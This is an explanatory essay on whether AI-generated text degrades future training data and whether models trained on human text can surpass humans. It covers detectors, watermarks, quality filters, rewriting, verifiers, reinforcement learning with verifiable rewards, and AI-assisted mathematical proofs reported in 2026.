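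The most serious challenge to the collapse model is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi's main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to biologists everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge each period, which makes total collapse impossible. In the earlier example with Σ² = 0.1, an AI contribution of 1 per period would keep the stock at about 2.7 even if people stopped learning entirely, compared with 5 before.

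A larger contribution would raise that level, and a large enough one would leave the community knowing more than it did before AI. Acemoglu and colleagues expect such contributions mainly where a machine can check the answer, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect AI output to become self-referential.

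## Can selection and checking make AI output good training data?

If people publish less, developers have more reason to use the AI text that replaces human writing, or at least to stop it from doing harm. They can use archives, detectors and watermarks to keep AI text out of the training corpus. They can also use quality filters, rewriting and verifiers to try to make text worth learning from, regardless of who wrote it.

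### Archives from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to keep AI text out of training data is to use a cut-off date. A crawl from before November 2022 contains very little AI text, so a developer can use it without a detector. But a cut-off removes everything people have written since. If 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated for mid-2025, a cut-off discards nearly two human-written sites for every site made with AI. The model would learn nothing about later events, software or research, and would gradually fall behind current writing. Older crawls can form the base of a training corpus, but a developer still has to decide what to do with newer pages.

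### AI-text detection

A detector lets a developer keep recent human pages and remove only those that look machine-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 academic abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each abstract: a light rewrite, a rewrite made with access to the full article, and a new abstract written from the article alone.

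Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports the same result for 200 human texts from a standard benchmark. So filtering with commercial detectors seems to remove very little unaltered human prose.

They miss much more. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38.4%. Karr and colleagues then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to evade detection, and both detectors missed more than 96%. Suppose a developer applied them to a crawl in which 24% of pages contain AI text, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. If web pages were as easy to classify as abstracts, and the detector removed no human pages, the result would be:

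| Filter | AI text missed | AI share of the remaining crawl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% |
| GPTZero | 38.4% | 11% |
| Pangram | 13.5% | 4% |
| Either, if all the AI text went through a humanizer | over 96% | 23% |

Filtering out text that a detector flags as AI also removes human ideas that a machine only polished. Pangram flagged 80% of the light rewrites from 2023 to 2025, although people did the research in them. It also flagged 27% of the published theology abstracts from those years but only 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Nobody knows how many of those researchers used AI, but regardless, the filter would remove a much larger share of theology than of chemistry.

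Free detectors are more fragile. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of ordinary human documents and then altered the documents. Once the documents were paraphrased, one detector flagged 20% of them and another flagged 14%. Inserting invisible characters made a third detector flag 98%. A developer would therefore have to clean the text before running such a detector.

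Developers can also give pages that look machine-generated less weight instead of deleting them. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector to estimate how likely each text is to be human-written, then sampled the likelier ones more often for training. They used only detectors with under 200 million parameters, because a filter for web data has to process huge amounts of text with little compute. In tests with two small language models, the method prevented collapse and improved performance when the mixture contained enough human text, but it can't help much where human text is missing.

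The damage such a filter has to prevent depends heavily on how the text was generated. When Drayson and colleagues trained SmolLM2 for nine generations, each on the previous generation's output, perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8 with unbiased sampling. It rose to 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9, and to 90 when the model always chose the most probable token. With GPT-2, however, unbiased sampling did more damage than a temperature of 0.9, raising perplexity from 29 to 59 rather than to 45. Unbiased sampling therefore doesn't reliably prevent the damage, and developers can't control the settings used to generate text on the web anyway.

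### Watermarks and provenance records

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists watermarks among the proposed ways to filter out synthetic data. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Human text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. Watermarks work better for articles than for short comments, because a short text can more easily match the pattern by chance. If 120 of 200 tokens come from the favoured half, the text is probably watermarked, because only about 0.3% of human texts would reach that count by chance. If 12 of 20 tokens do, the evidence is weak, because about 25% of human texts would reach that count.

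Checking text for a watermark takes little compute, but it requires the key or the help of whoever holds it. Rewording the text with another model weakens the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. If half of the AI text in the crawl carried a working watermark, removing that text would lower the AI share from 24% to about 14%.

A provenance record is a signed note, attached to a file, that states which person or tool made the file. It works best for files that stay intact, such as photographs. Text usually loses its record when someone copies and pastes it, so a missing record is not evidence that AI wrote the text. A developer could train only on text that a trusted publisher vouches for, but that would exclude most human writing on the web.

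### Quality filters

Quality filters score a page for clarity and information, regardless of who wrote it, and training on high-scoring pages can produce a better model. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on pages that a classifier for educational value had scored 4 or 5 and on pages it had scored 0 or 1. The model's average benchmark score was 11.8 out of 100 with the high-scoring pages and 8.8 with the low-scoring ones.

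Strict filters discard about 90% of a web crawl. They also can't tell whether a fluent page is true, and some may favour AI text. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, describes a classifier whose examples of good text were AI-generated instructions and popular posts from Reddit's "explain like I'm five". It learned to separate these from general web text, so it probably gives high scores to anything that reads like chatbot output.

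A filter can also make a model look better than it is. In another experiment in *Gaperon*, the team hid 35 documents with benchmark questions among 99,965 web pages and had several classifiers rank them all. How likely a classifier was to favour such questions depended strongly on how it had been trained. If a classifier favours them, leaked questions survive the filter and raise test scores without a matching gain in ability.

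### Rewriting human pages with a model

A developer can have a model rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. This removes clutter and bad prose and ideally keeps the facts. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when such rewriting helps. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from Common Crawl, either in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. It also wrote "textbooks" from only keywords or outlines found in the crawl. The team mixed each kind of text with ordinary web pages and measured how well the models trained on it predicted text from various other sources.

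With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Generated textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than web text, and so did a mixture that was two thirds textbooks. This fits the idea that a rewritten page keeps facts a person supplied, whereas a textbook generated from a keyword contains only what the generator had already learned.

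Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size, which is close to an intelligence ceiling for that kind of training. The mixture with one third clear rewrites had the lowest estimated loss, below that of web text alone, so a single round of synthetic data seems to have raised the ceiling. But the estimate extrapolates from small models, and nobody trained a second generation on the first one's output. The web text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning that a standard filter would also have done.

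Niklaus and colleagues addressed that last problem by comparing rewritten pages with filtered web text. A small model turned pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials. They trained each model on about 21 billion tokens in total, either all rewritten text or half rewritten text and half original pages:

| Format of the rewritten pages | Score with rewritten text only | Score with half original pages |
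|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat the best plain web corpus in the comparison, which scored 13.77. Replacing half of the high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

Rewriting the original pages lost something useful. Models trained on rewritten text did better at factual questions and reading comprehension but worse at common-sense tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for an everyday story. Rewriting can also drop details. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) turns web documents into Wikipedia-style articles, which shortens the average document from 1,243 tokens to 708.

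The best proportion of rewritten text is unsettled. Kang and colleagues found an optimum of about 30%, while scores in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments peaked at 60 to 80%. The two teams measured performance differently. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary text, which models do better at when they have seen a lot of it. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which look much like the rewritten pages, and they warn against confusing better data with data that merely match the format of the test.

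The cost is modest, because using a large generator helps little. For most prompts, a generator with 1 billion parameters was about as good as one with 27 billion, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 hours of high-end processor time to produce 486 billion tokens, which would cost about $44,000 at $3 an hour.

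### What developers disclose

Developers already use rewritten text at very large scale. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion are rewritten web pages, 1 trillion are text in other languages, and 0.8 trillion are code. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text had gone into that mix, it would make up about 40%, but the report doesn't give the actual share.

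That is comparable to the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining data of the K2 models. Niklaus and colleagues add that the Nemotron-CC project rephrased 2 trillion tokens and that several other recent models used hundreds of billions. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists deliberately made synthetic data. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft's Phi-4 relied heavily on synthetic data, and that its developers reported limited factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

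These disclosures concern text that developers commissioned. They show that a competitive model can be trained on data that includes trillions of synthetic tokens, but they are not evidence that a similar amount of unselected AI text would be harmless.

### Why reworking data adds no information about the world

Rewriting has a limit that no prompt can remove. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something outside them. If *M* is some fact about the world, *D* is the data a model has seen, and *Y* is anything the model computes from *D* alone, then

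*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*),

where *I* measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another.

Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and a web page has a 90% chance of getting it right. The page carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. If a model rewrites the page and accidentally reverses the answer 10% of the time, the new version has an 82% chance of being right and carries only 0.32 bits. Combining a thousand such rewrites can recover at most the original 0.53 bits, because they all derive from the same page. A second page by someone who investigated the question independently, and who is also right 90% of the time, raises the total to 0.74 bits.

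This seems to conflict with the finding that rewriting helps. Zenil and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the information that data contain from the information a learner can extract with limited time and computing power. For example, a list of 1,024 entries with a single 1 at an unknown position contains 10 bits of information about that position, but a learner that can inspect only half the entries gains 5.5 bits on average. More inspection makes more of the information usable without adding any to the list. Rewriting a confusing page as a table may work the same way, which would explain why a small generator is enough.

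The inequality therefore limits what a model can learn from a fixed set of data, but not how quickly it approaches that limit. Models may still be far from the limit, in which case reworked data could improve them for a long time.

### Why a closed loop needs an outside standard

A model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best become a copy, and Zenil and colleagues derive this from the training objective. If the old model assigns probabilities *Q* to texts and the new one assigns probabilities *R*, training minimises

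*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*).

The first term is the entropy of the old model's output, which does not depend on the new model. The second measures how much the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that models trained on their own output need correction by an outside standard, though not necessarily from people. If models from the same family both write and judge the answers, rising scores may show only that the models increasingly agree. Even a large amount of human text may correct very little if it repeats what the model has already learned.

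A verifier can thus supply what rewriting cannot, because each verdict may carry information that was not in the generator's training data. How much depends on how well the verdict separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 300 are right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and some share of the wrong ones:

| Wrong answers accepted | Answers kept | Right answers among them | Share right |
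|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 270 | 79% |
| 60% | 690 | 270 | 39% |
| 90% | 900 | 270 | 30% |

A good verifier raises the share of right answers in the dataset from 30% to 79%. A verifier that shares many of the generator's errors accepts 60% of the wrong answers and raises the share to only 39%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate only makes the dataset smaller.

Checking multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Before checking, there are 3 right answers for every 7 wrong ones. The good verifier multiplies these odds by 90/10, or 9, and the poor one by 90/60, or 1.5. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates as the good one, but independent mistakes, would multiply the odds by 9 again and make the set 97% right. Running the same automatic check twice would achieve nothing. Checking also wastes work, since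 even the good verifier discards 660 of the 1,000 answers, including 30 right ones.

### Theory and experiments on verified data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. Their theory covers a task with two possible answers and an unlimited supply of generated examples. If the verifier accepts a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones, training on the accepted examples succeeds when the generator's error rate is below

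*p** = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The error rate in the example above is 70%, so training succeeds with the good verifier, which gives a threshold of 90%, and fails with the poor one, which gives a threshold of 60%. The formula amounts to requiring that more than half of the accepted answers are right. When they are, the errors cancel out over unlimited data and the new model becomes perfect; otherwise it learns the opposite of the truth.

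The requirement should be less strict for real tasks, which usually have many possible wrong answers, because scattered errors reinforce one another less. An experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this expectation. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for small matrices. About 20% of its answers were correct to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, but one trained on answers that a perfect checker had approved was nearly twice as accurate.

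Imperfect checkers helped too. The new model overtook the original at a threshold *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that accepts every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic as before, only about a third of the answers accepted by such a checker were right.

The experiment also showed that the model was better at producing correct answers than at recognising them. When it proposed 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the answer it gave the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

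A more capable model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles and tried several ways of selecting the best summaries. Selection by the newer Llama 3 was about as useful as picking at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better. It used no outside standard, but the articles were not in the model's original training data, so they supplied new human text. The most successful method compared each summary with one written by a professional, which requires the human data that synthetic data is meant to replace.

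Feng and colleagues studied a single round of selection. Yi, Liu and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating, checking and retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). In their linear model, the verifier accepts data close enough to its own estimate of the truth, and each round pulls the new model towards that estimate.

As a simplified example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, the model's estimate starts at 12, and each round closes 20% of the gap between the model and the verifier. After five rounds the model's estimate is 9.98, which is almost exactly right, but after twenty it is 9.03, an error of nearly 1. A model that started at 10.5 would end up less accurate than it began. Verification can therefore produce early gains that later stop or reverse, and the model converges on the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

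In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau. An image model trained on only 500 real digits generated new ones, and a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits selected the most realistic 10% for each numeral. After 40 rounds of retraining, the best model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, results plateaued early or got worse. The generator improved because the verifier provided information from real digits that the generator had never seen.

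The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when a model trains on the same amount of selected output in each round, its performance first improves and then declines. Performance holds up better when the amount grows from round to round.

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network as the filter. This avoids the need for growing samples, at least in simple statistical models. But the filter first needs examples that people or a machine have labelled good or bad, so it is only as reliable as those labels.

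### What selection leaves out

Even a perfect verifier can reduce variety. Suppose a generator attempts 900 common problems and solves 60% of them, and attempts 100 rare ones and solves 5%. The verifier accepts 540 common solutions and 5 rare ones, all correct, so the rare share falls from 10% of the problems to 0.9% of the training data. A model trained on this data would get better at what it could already do but have few examples from which to learn the rest. Selection by human preference has a similar effect. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeatedly training on the outputs people like best maximises their approval but eventually destroys diversity.

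Too much uniformity in training data can do more harm than errors. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 mathematics texts from each of two generators. Every text by Qwen3 had a clearly marked problem and solution, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's messier texts produced better models. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts by Qwen3 began with the same word, "Problem", which the team describes as template collapse. A verifier that checked each text for completeness would have rated Qwen3's output higher, because it would have missed repetition that is visible only across the whole set.

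Developers can compensate by setting quotas or by spending more attempts on rare problems. To restore the 10% share in the example, the generator would need about 1,200 attempts at rare problems instead of 100. But quotas protect only the categories that someone has defined. Yi and colleagues set a quota for each numeral, but their verifier still disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

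## Can models trained on human text surpass humans?

A verifier can only approve answers that a generator produces. If the generator learned by imitating people, its best answers may be no better than theirs. In that case, AI would level off near the human level, however clean and varied its training data became.

### The case for a human-level cap

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (Dearnaley, 2023) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate whatever wrote its training text, which on the web was mostly people ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion). A larger model simulates them more accurately, but pretraining doesn't teach it to write like someone far more capable than all of them, because the training text contains nothing by such a person. A huge model might portray an average person better than any novelist or actor could, but the person it portrays would still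 have only average ability.

The cap is higher than what one person can write alone. Groups draft, edit and debate Wikipedia articles and scientific papers over weeks or months. Dearnaley expects a very capable model to produce text of that quality in a single pass.

Developers can also prompt or fine-tune a model to act like someone cleverer than the people who wrote its training data. Dearnaley uses IQ as a rough scale but doubts that very high values mean much. Human text becomes scarce around an IQ of 160, so extrapolation might reach 180, perhaps 200, and 240 on a generous assumption. Imagining a cleverer mind that does the same things faster and with fewer mistakes is fairly easy, but it is much harder to predict how such a mind would solve problems that defeat everyone in the training data, or what a society of such minds would have learned from one another. Going further would take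 a new internet's worth of text written at the higher level, which Dearnaley expects to be slow and expensive.

One reader of the post objected that text depends on the world as well as on its writer. A physicist can read a result off an instrument, but a model that has to predict the result before seeing it needs to understand the physics. The prediction task therefore rewards even knowledge that no human has. In principle this removes the cap, but a model may never extract such knowledge from a finite amount of text, and a model that does may still write what a person would write.

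An imitator can also beat most of the people it imitates by pooling their answers. If 60% of writers answer a yes-or-no question correctly, a perfect imitator answers it correctly 60% of the time. If it always chooses its most probable answer instead, it is right every time. This method fails on questions that most writers get wrong, and a model would have to get many of those right to surpass the best experts.

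In a postscript, Dearnaley exempted fields with quick, reliable and affordable feedback, naming mathematics, actions in simulated environments and perhaps coding. Automatic checks might take a model far past human level in these fields. Dearnaley doubted this would work for all the technical skills an intelligence explosion needs, and suggested that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before comparable AI scientists.

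### How a model learns from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns such feedback into training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. *Attempt.* The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight, each drawn at random from its own probabilities.
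2. *Check.* A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests.
3. *Reward.* A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one 0.
4. *Update.* Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

A common method, called GRPO, measures each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in the update is

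*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

When two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a correct solution whether or not a person would have written it. A proof nobody has thought of gets the same reward as a textbook proof, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce more proofs like the new one. The quality of human examples therefore doesn't cap how much reward a model can get.

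The supply of problems can still set a ceiling. A program that compares final answers needs an answer key, so somebody must already have solved the problem. Software tests need only a description of what the code should do, and a proof checker needs only a precise statement of the theorem. A model can therefore practise on theorems that no human has proved, although it learns from them only if some attempts succeed.

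### Why AlphaZero is a special case

AlphaZero started from the rules of the game and random moves, without training on any human games. At each turn, it searched through possible continuations and found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger.

Few tasks allow this. The rules of chess or Go describe everything that can happen, so a computer can play millions of games without collecting any outside data, and determining the result of each game with certainty takes almost no computation. Self-play also always gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength. Neither side could win every time, so the games remained informative at every level. A language model working through a fixed list of problems soon solves some easily and keeps failing at others,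 and it can learn little from either.

Yue and colleagues point to another difference, the number of possible actions. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Two Go players who move at random will still finish a game with a winner, but random tokens almost never form a proof.

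RLVR therefore has to start from a pretrained model, which has learned from human text to produce correct answers often enough for training to reward them. Yue and colleagues suspect that this starting point also limits the model. Attempts that depart from familiar patterns mostly fail, so training discourages them, and the model may never find the rare unfamiliar approach that works.

### Does the training add ability or only reliability?

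To find out, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@*k* with a high *k* therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so.

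In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
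| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a new problem at the first attempt. With 256 attempts, however, it solved about 43 fewer of the new problems than before training. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Given enough attempts at a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved.

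Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, because answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers the model could guess, and the crossover remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach but does not create new ones.

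Even on that reading, models are still some way below the ceiling. The trained model solved 28.3% of new problems on its first attempt, while the untrained model could solve 69.1% when given 256 attempts. Training a model to solve all of that 69.1% on the first attempt would therefore more than double the score.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised performance at every number of attempts tested. But it requires a stronger model, so the strongest model would have to improve some other way.

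*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can destroy a model's ability to solve problems that it already solves only rarely. The paper attributes the loss to the model's early commitment to a wrong approach. If a correct approach comes up in 1% of attempts, all eight attempts in a set will miss it 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training can shift probability between the wrong approaches, or strengthen habits that are rewarded on other problems, until the correct approach almost never appears. This resembles the loss of the tail in model collapse, even though every reward was accurate.

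### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. During ordinary RLVR, a model with 7 billion parameters became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The losses grew as training went on. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the model's average score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

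Chen and colleagues blame the choice of training problems. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't increase the number of problems it is able to solve. The training only makes the model favour the solutions it already produces most often. When the team trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. Those failed attempts gave the team no successes to reward, so they penalised the failures, which made the model less likely to repeat its usual wrong answers.

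The final method's gains were small. On a 30-problem competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by 0.4 percentage points or less. So the experiment refutes the claim that RLVR must shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but it is weak evidence that RLVR can expand that range much.

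Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained larger gains with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with ordinary RLVR. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added new information, as in distillation, but a few dozen were enough for the model to start learning from its own attempts.

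### New combinations of old skills

A model could also surpass people by combining known methods in ways nobody has tried. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether RLVR teaches this. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem required both. Their scores also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

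Practice at combining skills seems to determine whether models can solve problems more complex than those they trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by joining two others, and then did better on problems made by joining three. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 58% to 78%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised reaching a target number by combining given numbers. They learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with structures that were absent from their training.

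*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether a model needs to see examples of combined skills before RLVR begins. When its earlier training included some two-part examples, the model improved substantially at chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it did not improve at all, even though it had every skill the chains required. The paper notes that this conflicts with other work in which RLVR taught models to combine skills they already had. Some theory also suggests that a model needs a starting point. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already has a reasonable chance of giving good answers.

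*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve problems that used to be out of reach by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. The chance of completing a long argument is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. At 90% per step, a model completes a 100-step argument about three times in 100,000, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time.

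This makes the dispute partly about words. Any model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense no training ever adds a solution. An intelligence ceiling depends on whether a model can find the solution in a realistic number of attempts, and small improvements per step can be enough to make that possible. The experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on school and competition mathematics, so they can't show how far much larger models would get with more training and harder problems.

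### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Research mathematics is a more direct test of the human-level cap. No text contains the solution to an open problem, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which makes every step explicit.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by little more than √*x*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. By then, experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs had checked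 the logic. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

Alpöge contributed a great deal. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes deciding to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steering the work to the right analogous case. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude proposed a crucial quantity in the argument that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof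 alone.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI announced a proof, fully written in Lean, that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results hours before the announcement, from work with Alpöge that built on a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

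How much OpenAI's agents relied on human work is in dispute. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, human mathematicians had already developed much of the approach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the harder case, in which no outside force acts on the fluid, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

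The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

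This last case is the clearest evidence against a human-level cap, because nobody guided the model to the central idea. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 other mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. People still chose the problems, and the model failed on most of them. It received about 4,000, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). But a system that could only reproduce human work would have solved none of these problems.

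A company that tries thousands of open problems will find some that happen to suit AI. This selection effect is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis than for most of these results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had said in advance that an AI proving it would be a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

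### What the proofs refute

Together these results show that models are not capped at human level in fields where a computer can check the answer. They also undermine a premise of Dearnaley's argument, that no text exists from which a model could learn to do better than people. Such text now exists in mathematics, and the next models can train on it. Dearnaley did, however, expect mathematics to be the exception in a postscript, which fits the results well.

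They are less informative about the dispute over RLVR. A model can surpass its usual level without further training if it makes many attempts and a checker picks out the one that works. An idea that comes up once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing if 10,000 agents each try once. None of the accounts separates what the models had learned from what large-scale search and checking added. Even if much of the success came from search, people can still use the proofs, and a developer can train the next model on them so that it needs fewer attempts.

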